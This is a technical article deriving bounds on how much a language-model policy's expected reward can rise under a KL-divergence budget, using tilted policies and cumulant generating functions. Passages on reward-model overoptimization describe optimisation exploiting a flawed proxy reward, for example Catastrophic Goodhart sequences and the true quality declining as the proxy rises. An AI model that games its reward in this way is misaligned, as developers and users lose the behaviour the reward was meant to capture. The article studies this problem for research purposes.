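# Bounds on reward improvement under KL-constrained policy updates

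## Policies, rewards and the KL budget

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a probability distribution over actions. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Many training methods start from a policy that already works fairly well and shift its probabilities towards responses with higher scores, while keeping the new policy close to the old one. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. Limiting this divergence also limits how much the policy's average score can rise. That limit depends on how widely scores vary among the old policy's responses, and its exact form comes from information theory. It matters to AI alignment because the score that developers optimise is seldom exactly what they want.

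### Reward, gain and divergence

The reference policy, π_ref, is the fixed distribution over responses from which the update starts. The updated policy is π. The reward r gives each response y a number r(y). Sometimes a program computes it, for instance by comparing an answer with the correct one. Sometimes it comes from a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's judgements which of several responses they would prefer. The reward gain G is the expected reward under π minus the expected reward under π_ref. The KL divergence is the average, under π, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

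KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero when the two policies coincide and positive otherwise.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: A is poor (reward 0), B is passable (reward 1), and C is good (reward 2). The table shows three possible updates alongside the reference policy.

| | Reference | Spread policy | Split policy | All-C policy |
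|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (r = 0) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Probability of B (r = 1) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of C (r = 2) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected reward | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Gain G | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| KL(π‖π_ref), in nats | 0 | 0.237 | 0.714 | 2.303 |
| KL(π_ref‖π), in nats | 0 | 0.220 | infinite | infinite |

For the spread policy, the terms of the sum are 0.3 · log(0.3/0.6) = −0.208 for A, 0.4 · log(0.4/0.3) = 0.115 for B and 0.3 · log(0.3/0.1) = 0.330 for C, for a total of 0.237 nats. The total is never negative, although single terms can be. A divergence in nats is easier to interpret through its exponential, which is the typical factor (strictly, the geometric mean) by which π makes its own responses more likely than π_ref did. The all-C policy makes C ten times as likely as before, so its divergence is log 10 = 2.303 nats.

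The split policy brings the same gain as the spread policy at three times the divergence, because it removes B altogether, which does not change the average reward. The divergence sets a ceiling on the gain but, as this example shows, does not determine it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, make the same observation about language models, where some changes to a policy increase KL without increasing reward, while small, well-aimed changes can alter behaviour a good deal.

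For a language model, both the gain and the divergence are averages over prompts and responses. Nobody can sum over every possible sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model builds text from), so the training program usually samples responses from π and adds up the log-ratios token by token, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes. The figures in nats that experimenters report are therefore mostly estimates.

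### Why the order of the arguments matters

KL divergence is not a true distance, since swapping the two policies changes its value. For the spread policy, the value changes only slightly, from 0.237 to 0.220. For the split policy, KL(π_ref‖π) is infinite because π_ref gives B a probability of 0.3 and the split policy gives it zero. KL(π‖π_ref) stays finite when π drops a response that π_ref gives, but becomes infinite when π uses a response that π_ref never gives. If π put a probability of even one in a million on a fourth response D, with π_ref(D) = 0, the ratio would have a zero in its denominator, so no finite budget allows D, however high its reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook account of deep learning theory, states that as the weight of a penalty on divergence falls to zero, the best policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those that the reference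 supports.

Language models rarely give a sequence a probability of exactly zero, so in practice a KL budget limits how often a policy can produce very unlikely sequences rather than excluding them entirely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for token sequences that would score highly with one reward model. Their best sequence had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2-chat. A policy that produced it 1% of the time, and otherwise matched Llama's average reward, would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in expected reward.

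Papers differ in the order of the two policies in the KL divergence. The standard choice for training language models is KL(π‖π_ref), which machine-learning papers often call the reverse KL, but some of the work below uses KL(π_ref‖π). The two are nearly equal for very small updates, but for large ones, knowing one gives little information about the other.

### A limit or a price

The hard-constrained problem is to maximise expected reward over policies with KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ ε, where ε is the KL budget. The penalised problem is to maximise expected reward minus λ · KL(π‖π_ref), where λ is the weight on the KL term. In the example, a budget of 0.3 nats allows the spread policy and rules out the other two. With λ = 1, the penalised objective is 0.263 higher for the spread policy than for the reference (0.5 − 0.237), and 0.803 lower for the all-C policy than for the reference. With λ = 0.1, the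 all-C policy does better than the spread policy, with a gain over the reference of 1.270 compared with 0.476.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, sets the two problems side by side. Their solutions have the same form, the reference policy reweighted exponentially according to reward, and a suitable λ reproduces the effect of a given ε. (Many papers write β for λ; Mroueh writes β for its inverse.)

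In practice, a budget and a penalty differ in the quantity that the developer controls. A budget is in nats, whereas λ is in units of reward per nat, so doubling every reward halves the penalty's weight relative to the reward. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same λ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore set an approximate budget by adjusting λ at each step, raising it by up to 2% if the divergence was above target and lowering it by up to 2% if it was below. Their targets were 6 nats for a model that wrote vivid descriptions and 10 nats for one that wrote cheerful prose. Other developers have set λ so low that the penalty has little effect. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement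 Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a λ of 0.001. Divergences in those runs typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was less than 0.1 units of reward, and the team suspected that it was unnecessary.

### Fixed and moving centres

The policies within a given KL budget of some stated centre form a trust region. In the language-model work above, the centre is fixed at the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. An older use of the idea moves the centre at every step. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) look for the best new policy within a small divergence of the previous one, then repeat the search from there. They limit KL(π_old‖π) to make each step reliable, because data gathered with one policy are a poor guide to the performance of a distant one. Their theory suggested a penalty, but the coefficient it prescribed would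 have made the steps very small, so they used a hard constraint, which allowed larger ones. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) add that it is hard to find one coefficient that suits different problems, or even a single problem from start to finish. Their method, PPO, became a common choice for training language models. In its main form, it removes the incentive to push the probability ratio between the new and old policies outside a narrow band. They also tried a self-adjusting KL penalty on simulated robots, with targets between 0.003 and 0.03 nats per update, whereas Ziegler and colleagues' 6 and 10 nats were for a whole course of training.

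A KL penalty measured from the latest policy limits how far the policy moves in each round of training, but not how far it moves in total. Suppose that each round maximises reward minus λ times this divergence, and solves that problem exactly. Each round then multiplies the probability of every response by exp(r/λ), up to normalisation, where r is the response's reward. After k rounds the factor is exp(k·r/λ), the same as after one round from the original reference with coefficient λ/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives this equivalence, though in its experiments moving the reference led to a higher true reward than lowering the coefficient did. A bound on the reward gain over the whole of training therefore requires the divergence from the initial policy.

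### Why developers limit the divergence

The main concern is that the reward model is trained on comparisons between responses that usually come from the reference policy or something near it. Further away the model has to extrapolate, and optimisation will favour responses whose reward it overestimates. One purpose of the penalty used by Ziegler and colleagues was to keep the policy within the range where the reward is valid. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* reports a direct test of this problem. The team trained a reward model on each half of its comparison data, then optimised policies against one model while scoring them with the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the model not used for optimisation gave lower scores.

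Developers also want to keep what the reference model can already do. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue a text in a given style, the human raters judged only the style, and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. A more general worry is forgetting, the loss of old abilities as a model learns a new task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and found that divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. A quadratic function of the divergence accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting in a toy image-classification problem and 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 (about 27% of the variance) and cases in which a larger divergence did not come with more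 forgetting. Both studies used KL(π_ref‖π), so neither is direct evidence about the budget ε. They make it plausible that staying close to the reference model protects old abilities, but they do not show how much protection a given number of nats provides.

Some developers have stopped limiting the divergence. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models on long chains of reasoning, drops the KL term because such models move far from their starting point anyway. Its reward is also a simple rule, 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects instead that a smaller region limits the damage a flawed reward can do but doesn't correct the reward inside that region. Both points seem right, but neither affects the bounds, because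 a policy trained without a KL term still has some divergence from its reference, and the bound for that divergence applies to it.

### How much gain a budget allows

Given a budget of ε nats, then, how large can G be? The answer for every ε at once is a curve, the reward-KL frontier. Its exact shape depends on the whole distribution of reward under π_ref, but one simple bound covers many cases:

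G ≤ σ√(2ε)

Here σ measures how widely the reward spreads under the reference policy. If the reward follows a normal distribution, σ is its standard deviation. With σ = 1, a budget of half a nat allows a gain of at most 1, 2 nats allow 2, and 8 nats allow 4. Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the budget, and the gain allowed per nat is largest when the budget is small. The change in probabilities grows even faster than the budget. At 2 nats the updated policy typically makes its own responses about 7 times as likely as the reference did, and at 8 nats about 3,000 times.

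In general σ is larger than the standard deviation, and using the standard deviation in its place can give a ceiling that is too low. In the three-response example, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.67. With σ = 0.67, the formula gives a ceiling of 0.46 at the spread policy's 0.237 nats, but that policy gains 0.5. For a reward confined to an interval, half the interval's length is always a safe value for σ. Here that value is 1, which gives a ceiling of 0.69, above the spread policy's gain.

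Experiments showed the square-root relationship before anyone explained it as a bound for language models. Both of the 2022 papers above found that the reward being optimised grew roughly in proportion to √KL, although in Gao and colleagues' experiments the quality that reward was meant to measure eventually declined. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* suggests, as one of its "bolder guesses", that this linear relationship between reward and √KL might be an upper bound. In 2024, Mroueh applied a known inequality from probability theory to prove the bound for every reward whose tails under π_ref are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The bound can fail without this condition. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the upper tail is heavy enough, a policy can have an arbitrarily large expected reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

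## The largest possible gain for a given KL budget

The ceiling σ√(2ε) depends on the reward distribution only through σ, and for most distributions no policy reaches it. The exact frontier follows from the fact that KL divergence is never negative. The same derivation shows why the policies on the frontier are exponential reweightings of the reference policy.

### The Donsker-Varadhan formula

Let P and Q be two distributions over responses, and write E_P and E_Q for averages under them. Since log x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x,

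−KL(P‖Q) = E_P[log(Q/P)] ≤ E_P[Q/P − 1] ≤ 0

So the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q coincide. Now take any function f that gives each response a number, and use it to reweight Q:

Q_f(y) = Q(y) · exp(f(y)) / E_Q[exp f]

This reweighting is exponential tilting. Responses with a high f become more likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1. The logarithm of the ratio Q_f/Q is f minus a constant, log E_Q[exp f]. Averaging it under P gives

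KL(P‖Q) − KL(P‖Q_f) = E_P[f] − log E_Q[exp f]

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, starts from a slightly more general equation, which compares two tilted versions of the same distribution, and obtains a whole group of standard results from it by substitution. One substitution is enough here. KL(P‖Q_f) cannot be negative, so dropping it leaves an inequality:

KL(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[f] − log E_Q[exp f]

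The choice f = log(P/Q) turns Q_f into P and the inequality into an equality. (If P never gives some response that Q does, f would have to be minus infinity there, but large negative values come as close to equality as anyone likes.) The divergence is therefore the supremum of the right-hand side over all f:

KL(P‖Q) = sup over f of { E_P[f] − log E_Q[exp f] }

This is the Donsker-Varadhan formula. In its dual, the Gibbs variational principle, f stays fixed and P varies, and log E_Q[exp f] is the supremum over P of E_P[f] − KL(P‖Q). Physicists use the principle to compute free energies, and machine-learning researchers know it as the evidence lower bound. In both versions, the expression being maximized falls short of its supremum by exactly KL(P‖Q_f), the divergence of P from the tilted distribution.

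### From the formula to a ceiling on the gain

Write r̄ for the mean reward under π_ref. To bound the reward gain, put π for P, π_ref for Q, and f = t(r − r̄) with t positive. The average of f under π is then t·G. The logarithm in the formula becomes the cumulant generating function of the reward,

ψ(t) = log E_ref[exp(t(r − r̄))]

where E_ref is the average under π_ref. The Donsker-Varadhan inequality now reads

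t·G ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + ψ(t)

The function ψ holds everything about the reward distribution that matters for the frontier. It starts at zero with zero slope, is never negative, and curves upwards. For small t it is close to half the variance times t², and as t grows the highest rewards increasingly dominate it. If the policy respects a budget of ε nats, dividing by t gives a ceiling on the gain for each t, and the lowest of these ceilings is the one to use:

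G ≤ inf over t > 0 of (ε + ψ(t)) / t

In the three-response example, the reference policy gives rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so ψ(t) = log(0.6 + 0.3e^t + 0.1e^(2t)) − 0.5t. For a budget of 0.297 nats, the ceiling is 0.718 at t = 0.5, 0.564 at t = 1 and 0.705 at t = 2. The minimum is at t = 1, so no policy within that budget gains more than 0.564.

The same inequality also answers the reverse question of how small the divergence can be for a given gain g. Rearranged, it puts KL(π‖π_ref) at or above t·g − ψ(t) for every t. The best of these lower bounds is the Legendre transform of ψ:

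ψ*(g) = sup over t of { t·g − ψ(t) }

The upper bound on the gain and this lower bound on the divergence are inverse functions. A gain g satisfies ψ*(g) ≤ ε exactly when t·g − ψ(t) ≤ ε for every t, or equivalently when g ≤ (ε + ψ(t))/t for every positive t. (Negative values of t give no useful constraint when g is positive.) The infimum above is thus the largest g for which ψ*(g) ≤ ε. In *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) use this inverse to bound how far the expected reward of an action can rise once an agent learns that the action is optimal.

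On a plot of ψ(t) against t, a straight line through the origin with slope g lies above the curve for small positive t. The transform ψ*(g) is the greatest vertical distance from the curve up to the line, which occurs where their slopes match, at ψ′(t) = g. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the vertical axis at −ψ*(g). Its slope is therefore the gain, and the depth of its intercept below the origin is the KL divergence, in nats, required for that gain.

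The largest possible gain for a budget ε is the slope of the line that starts at the point ε below the origin and is tangent to the curve ψ. A line from that point to the curve at t > 0 has slope (ε + ψ(t))/t, and the tangent has the smallest such slope. A bigger budget means a lower starting point and a steeper tangent. The tangent never crosses the curve, because ψ is convex. Dymetman obtains the convexity from the same equation without calculus, because the height of the curve above its tangent is a KL divergence between two tilted policies, which is never negative.

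### Kullback's inequality and the Chernoff bound

The lower bound on the divergence is an older result from statistics, known as Kullback's inequality. By this inequality, if P and Q are distributions of a number, KL(P‖Q) is at least the Legendre transform of Q's log moment generating function, evaluated at the mean of P. If we first subtract the mean of Q from the number, the bound becomes ψ*(G). It also holds for the divergence between policies, because grouping responses with the same reward cannot increase the divergence. Applied to two nearly identical distributions, Kullback's inequality gives the Cramér-Rao bound, which limits the precision of statistical estimates.

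The transform ψ* also appears in the Chernoff bound on rare events. *Feasible Frontiers for Sub-Gamma Envelopes* (2026) states the bound in its exact form: a random quantity exceeds its mean by g or more with probability at most exp(−ψ*(g)). This follows from the reward frontier. Suppose that a fraction p of reference responses beat the mean reward by at least g. A policy that samples from π_ref and keeps only these responses multiplies the probability of each by 1/p, so its divergence is log(1/p) and its gain is at least g. Any policy with a gain of at least g has a divergence of at least ψ*(g), so log(1/p) ≥ ψ*(g), which rearranges to p ≤ exp(−ψ*(g)). For example, a budget of 4.605 nats (log 100) allows an average gain equal to the margin that, by this bound, at most one reference response in 100 reaches.

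### The policies that reach the ceiling

So far the infimum is only an upper limit. To show that it is also achievable, take the reference policy tilted by the reward itself:

π_t(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(t·r(y)) / E_ref[exp(t·r)]

Subtracting r̄ from the reward changes the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the policy is the same whether or not the reward is centred. Its gain and divergence both come straight from ψ. Differentiating ψ gives the average of r − r̄ with each response weighted by exp(t(r − r̄)), which is the average under π_t. The gain is therefore ψ′(t). The logarithm of π_t/π_ref is t(r − r̄) − ψ(t), and its average under π_t is the divergence:

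G = ψ′(t)  and  KL(π_t‖π_ref) = t·ψ′(t) − ψ(t)

*Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori et al., 2026), a paper on risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, proves these two formulas for any bounded quantity. It also shows that the second derivative ψ″(t) is the variance of that quantity under the tilted distribution. Adding ψ(t) to the divergence and dividing by t gives ψ′(t), so the tilted policy exactly reaches the ceiling for its own divergence.

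Increasing t from zero traces the frontier. The table below lists the resulting policies for the three-response example. Its last column gives the divergence in the opposite direction.

| t | λ = 1/t | Probabilities of A, B, C | Gain G | KL(π_t‖π_ref) | KL(π_ref‖π_t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.439, 0.362, 0.199 | 0.260 | 0.068 | 0.062 |
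| 1 | 1 | 0.279, 0.379, 0.343 | 0.564 | 0.297 | 0.268 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.072, 0.268, 0.660 | 1.087 | 1.061 | 1.113 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.002, 0.052, 0.946 | 1.444 | 2.024 | 3.753 |
| limit | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1.500 | 2.303 | infinite |

The spread policy, which gave the three responses probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, is close to the frontier. It gains 0.5 with a divergence of 0.2367 nats from the reference, and the tilted policy with the same gain (t = 0.896) has a divergence of 0.2359 nats. The split policy has the same gain but a divergence of 0.714 nats. The difference between the split and tilted policies' divergences, 0.478 nats, equals the split policy's divergence from the tilted policy. Dymetman proves that this holds in general. For any policy with the same expected reward as the tilted policy, the divergence from the reference is the tilted policy's divergence from the reference plus the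 policy's divergence from the tilted policy, much as squared distances add up in a right-angled triangle. Every other policy with the same gain therefore diverges more from the reference than the tilted policy does.

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) shows that as t rises, the gain grows at the rate ψ″(t) and the divergence grows at t times that rate. The slope of the frontier is therefore 1/t, or λ. In the table, an additional hundredth of a nat raises the reward by about 0.005 units at t = 2 and by about 0.02 at t = 0.5.

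Whether the sweep over t covers every possible gain depends on the upper end of the reward distribution. If the reward is bounded, each mean between r̄ and the highest possible reward is matched by some t. If the reference policy gives top-scoring responses with probability p, using only those responses requires a KL divergence of log(1/p), and a larger budget gives no further gain. In the example, the frontier is flat beyond 2.303 nats. If the top score is a limit that no response attains, the KL divergence needed to approach it grows without bound. If the reward is unbounded, ψ may be infinite beyond some t, and larger gains may then be possible than any tilted policy achieves. For heavy-tailed rewards, ψ is infinite for every positive t, so the formula gives no finite upper bound on the gain.

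### Why a penalty gives the same curve

The equation behind the Donsker-Varadhan formula also explains why a penalty λ·KL leads to the same policies as a budget. With f = t(r − r̄) and t = 1/λ, multiplying through by λ gives

G − λ·KL(π‖π_ref) = λ·ψ(1/λ) − λ·KL(π‖π_t)

The left-hand side is the penalised objective minus its value for the reference policy. On the right, only the last term depends on π, and it is zero only when π = π_t. So the tilted policy is the unique best policy, with value λ·ψ(1/λ). For λ = 1 in the example, that value is 0.268, while the spread policy achieves 0.263.

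The tilted policy π_t also maximises the gain under a hard KL budget equal to its own divergence. If another policy had a higher gain without a higher divergence, it would also have a higher penalised objective, which contradicts the equation above. Since the divergence of π_t rises continuously with t, every budget below the point where the frontier becomes flat equals the divergence of π_t for some t.

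Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, reach the same conclusion through convex optimisation. The set of policies within a KL budget is convex, and the reference policy lies strictly inside it (Slater's condition). The constrained problem therefore has the same solution as a penalised one with a suitable λ. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) uses this argument with the sign reversed. The optimisation finds the worst case by shifting weight towards the simulated environments in which a policy does badly, again within a KL budget. The weights fall exponentially with the score, and a search over one variable determines how steeply they fall.

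The equivalence has two limits. First, a budget of log(1/p) allows the policy at the end of the curve, which uses only top-scoring responses, but no positive λ produces it exactly. Second, the argument assumes that every distribution over responses is available. A neural network can represent only some of them, and these need not form a convex set, so the best policy under a hard budget may be one that no λ selects. Even then, maximising the penalised reward over any restricted class amounts to finding the member with the smallest KL(π‖π_t), as Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*.

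People in several fields have found the exponential form independently. In statistical physics it is the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, with λ as the temperature. Control theorists derived it in the 2000s for problems that use KL divergence to penalize actions. According to Dymetman, people who fine-tune language models then largely rediscovered it.

### The gain as a sum of two divergences

For a tilted policy, ψ(t) has another interpretation. The logarithm of π_ref/π_t is ψ(t) − t(r − r̄), and the second term averages to zero under π_ref. So ψ(t) is simply KL(π_ref‖π_t), the divergence with its arguments in the opposite order. Since t·G equals KL(π_t‖π_ref) + ψ(t) for a tilted policy,

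G = λ · [ KL(π_t‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π_t) ]

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which treats the two policies symmetrically. In the table, the row for t = 2 gives 0.5 · (1.061 + 1.113) = 1.087, in agreement with the identity. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove the identity by solving the tilting formula for the reward, which is λ·log(π_t/π_ref) plus a constant, then averaging it under each policy and subtracting. The constant cancels and the two divergences remain.

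The identity holds for tilted policies but not in general. For example, the split policy has an infinite divergence in one direction but a gain of only 0.5. For an arbitrary policy π and any t, the identity has a third term: t·G = KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π_t) − KL(π‖π_t). Because KL(π‖π_t) is nonnegative, dropping it gives the ceiling again.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues present their result as an advance on the square-root bound, with the gain governed by the Jeffreys divergence "rather than" √KL. Despite this wording, the result does not imply that the square-root bound is wrong. It also does not imply that the best possible gain is proportional to the divergence, because the factor λ decreases along the frontier as the budget grows.

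If the reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, then ψ(t) = t²/2 and both divergences also equal t²/2. At t = 2, each divergence is 2 nats and λ is 0.5, so the identity gives a gain of 0.5 · (2 + 2) = 2, the same as the square-root formula. At t = 4, the divergences are four times as large but λ is halved, so the gain only doubles. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also work through the normal case and recover the square-root formula.

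For other rewards, σ√(2ε) is an upper bound on the frontier. In the three-response example with σ = 1, the bound at 0.297 nats is 0.771, while the exact maximum is 0.564. The bound is looser because it replaces ψ with a quadratic that is never smaller than ψ. Computing the bound requires only a value for σ, whereas computing the exact curve requires ψ at the relevant t.

The identity also has an inconvenience, in that both divergences involve the tilted policy, which nobody has before training. A second form avoids this. The tilted policy's expected reward is the reference average of w·r, where w = exp(r/λ)/E_ref[exp(r/λ)] is the factor by which tilting changes a response's probability. These factors average to 1 under π_ref, so subtracting the mean reward leaves a covariance:

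G = Cov_ref(r, w)

For t = 1 in the example, the factors for A, B and C are 0.464, 1.262 and 3.430. The average of w·r is 0.3 · 1.262 + 0.1 · 2 · 3.430 = 1.064, and subtracting the reference's average reward of 0.5 gives a gain of 0.564. Every quantity here is an average over reference responses, so developers can estimate the frontier from samples before any training. Replacing r with another score in the covariance, while keeping w the same, gives the change in that score's average.

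### A reward that is either right or wrong

For most rewards, ψ* has no simple formula. The exception that matters most in practice is a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which developers use to train models on mathematics and programming. Let p be the reference policy's success rate and q the updated policy's. Tilting multiplies the odds of success, q/(1 − q), by exp(t). Dymetman gives the exact price of a success rate q, which is the KL divergence between two biased coins:

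ψ*(q − p) = q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, so that p = 0.01.

| Success rate q | Least possible KL, in nats | Tilt strength t | Penalty weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.10 | 0.144 | 2.40 | 0.417 |
| 0.50 | 1.614 | 4.60 | 0.218 |
| 0.90 | 3.821 | 6.79 | 0.147 |
| 0.99 | 4.503 | 9.19 | 0.109 |
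| 1 | 4.605 | infinite | 0 |

Raising the success rate from 1% to 10% requires only about a seventh of a nat. Raising it from 1% to 50% requires 1.614 nats, and the same 49-point increase from 50% to 99% requires another 2.889. Reaching 100% from an initial success rate of p = 1% requires log(1/p) = log 100 = 4.605 nats. A model that initially succeeds once in a million attempts would need 13.8 nats, three times as much. Because the KL required grows only logarithmically as the initial success rate falls, a modest budget can in principle turn a rare success into a reliable one, provided that the initial rate is not zero.

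The table also shows that the same λ leads to different success rates when reference models start at different rates, which makes λ awkward to choose. Dymetman calculates the λ that would give a success rate of 90%. It is about 0.23 for a reference model that starts at 10% and about 0.45 for one that starts at 50%. For a model that starts at 90%, λ is infinite because no update is needed. Dymetman suggests choosing the target success rate and calculating λ from it, which requires an estimate of p.

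The policy that always succeeds with a KL divergence of 4.605 nats samples from the reference model and discards the wrong answers, which leaves the relative probabilities of the correct answers unchanged. Every other policy that is always right has a larger divergence. For example, if the 1% of correct responses consists of 1,000 equally likely ones, a policy that always gives the same correct response has a divergence of log 100,000 = 11.5 nats. Both policies have a reward of 1, so only the KL term favours the one that keeps the reference model's variety.

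Dymetman argues that in practice this preference can fail when λ is small and the network cannot represent the tilted policy. In a toy experiment with 27 sequences of three tokens, a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, and the reference policy is right about 35% of the time. The trained policy sees only the middle token when choosing the last one, so it cannot copy the first. At t = 5 it puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, although the other six correct sequences account for about half of the reference policy's correct answers. At t = 10 it puts 97% on just one sequence. Dymetman describes the general argument as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee, but the example shows that a trained policy can end up far from the always-correct policy closest in KL to the reference, even when its objective is computed exactly.

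### Budgets that average over prompts

The frontier extends with little extra work to gains and divergences averaged over many prompts. For each prompt x, the inequality t·G_x ≤ KL_x + ψ_x(t) holds, where G_x, KL_x and ψ_x are the gain, the divergence and the cumulant generating function for responses to that prompt. Averaging over prompts with the same t gives a ceiling on the average gain:

G ≤ inf over t > 0 of (ε + average of ψ_x(t)) / t

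Tilting the responses to every prompt with the same t reaches this ceiling. The best policy uses one t for all prompts, but the divergence usually differs from prompt to prompt. If an extra hundredth of a nat raised the reward more on one prompt than on another, moving it from the second prompt to the first would raise the average gain without changing the average divergence. At the optimum, the slope of the frontier, which is the exchange rate λ, is therefore the same for every prompt. The standard training objective, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues also use, has this property because it applies one λ to every prompt.

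Suppose two problems are equally common, and the reference model solves the first 1% of the time and the second 50% of the time. Setting t = 4.60 multiplies the odds of success by 99, which raises the first success rate to 50% and the second to 99%. Both gain 0.49, but the first problem uses 1.614 nats and the second 0.637, an average of 1.126. Capping each problem separately at 1.126 nats would reduce the average gain from 0.49 to 0.44. The second problem needs only 0.693 nats to reach 100%, so the rest of its budget would go unused, while the first would reach only about 39%.

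Differences in reward between prompts do not affect the largest possible gain. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves the tilted policy unchanged, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are normalised. This is convenient for reward models trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, since such data do not determine the constant. If all responses to a prompt have the same reward, then ψ_x = 0, and the prompt receives none of the KL budget and adds nothing to the gain.

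Pooling rewards from different prompts before calculating ψ can therefore give a ceiling that is far too high. Suppose half of all prompts are so easy that every response scores 1, and the other half are so hard that every response scores 0. The pooled rewards are split evenly between 0 and 1, so under the binary formula 0.693 nats could raise the average from 0.5 to 1. The true maximum gain is zero at any budget, because the apparent gain comes from making easy prompts more common, and the model does not choose its prompts. Choi and colleagues, who tilt a pool of rated items in their main experiments, note that doing so may change the mix of prompts. For a policy that must answer whatever prompts it receives, the right input to the frontier is the spread of reward among the responses to each prompt.

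## Simpler bounds from the tails of the reward

To compute the exact frontier, a developer needs ψ(t). For large t, ψ(t) depends mostly on a few very high rewards, and a sample of ordinary size may contain none of them. An upper bound on ψ is often easier to justify, for example when the reward has a known minimum and maximum. Each such bound gives a ceiling on the gain that depends on only one or two numbers.

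### The recipe

Suppose that ψ(t) ≤ φ(t) for every t between 0 and some limit, where φ is a simple function. Putting φ in place of ψ in the ceiling from the Donsker-Varadhan formula can only raise that ceiling, so

G ≤ inf over allowed t of (ε + φ(t)) / t

Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart (2012) prove the converse in *Concentration inequalities*. Suppose the ceiling holds for every policy, with the policy's own divergence in place of ε. Then t·G − KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ φ(t) for every policy and every allowed t. Since ψ(t) is the supremum of the left-hand side over all policies, ψ(t) ≤ φ(t). The tail conditions below are therefore necessary for the corresponding ceilings to hold for every policy. For example, if the ceiling σ√(2ε) holds for all policies at all budgets, then ψ(t) ≤ σ²t²/2 for every positive t, with the same σ.

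### Sub-Gaussian rewards

For a sub-Gaussian reward, φ(t) = σ²t²/2, and the quantity to minimise is

ε/t + σ²t/2

The first term falls as t grows and the second rises. The derivative, −ε/t² + σ²/2, is zero at t = √(2ε)/σ. At that point each term equals σ√(ε/2), and their sum is the square-root bound:

G ≤ σ√(2ε)

The variance proxy σ² can be much larger than the variance but never smaller, because ψ(t) is close to half the variance times t² when t is small. By the Chernoff bound, a sub-Gaussian reward exceeds its mean by x or more with probability at most exp(−x²/(2σ²)), and the same limit applies below the mean. The converse holds only with a larger variance proxy. If both tails stay under exp(−x²/(2v)), the argument in Boucheron and colleagues gives a proxy of 16v instead of v, which makes the ceiling four times as high. Evidence that the tails fall as fast as a normal distribution's therefore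 supports a ceiling that grows like √ε, but does not determine its constant factor.

### Bounded rewards

If every reward lies between a and b, no further knowledge of the distribution is necessary. Wassily Hoeffding proved the relevant lemma in 1963, and it takes only a few lines. The second derivative ψ″(t) is the variance of the reward under the tilted policy π_t. That policy's rewards also lie between a and b, so none is further than (b − a)/2 from the midpoint. Their variance is therefore at most (b − a)²/4. Since ψ and its slope are both zero at t = 0, integrating twice gives

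ψ(t) ≤ (b − a)²t²/8

This is the sub-Gaussian condition with σ = (b − a)/2, and the ceiling becomes

G ≤ (b − a)√(ε/2)

At 2 nats this ceiling equals b − a, the whole range of the reward. The gain can never exceed that range, so the ceiling adds no information for larger budgets, such as the 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in their runs.

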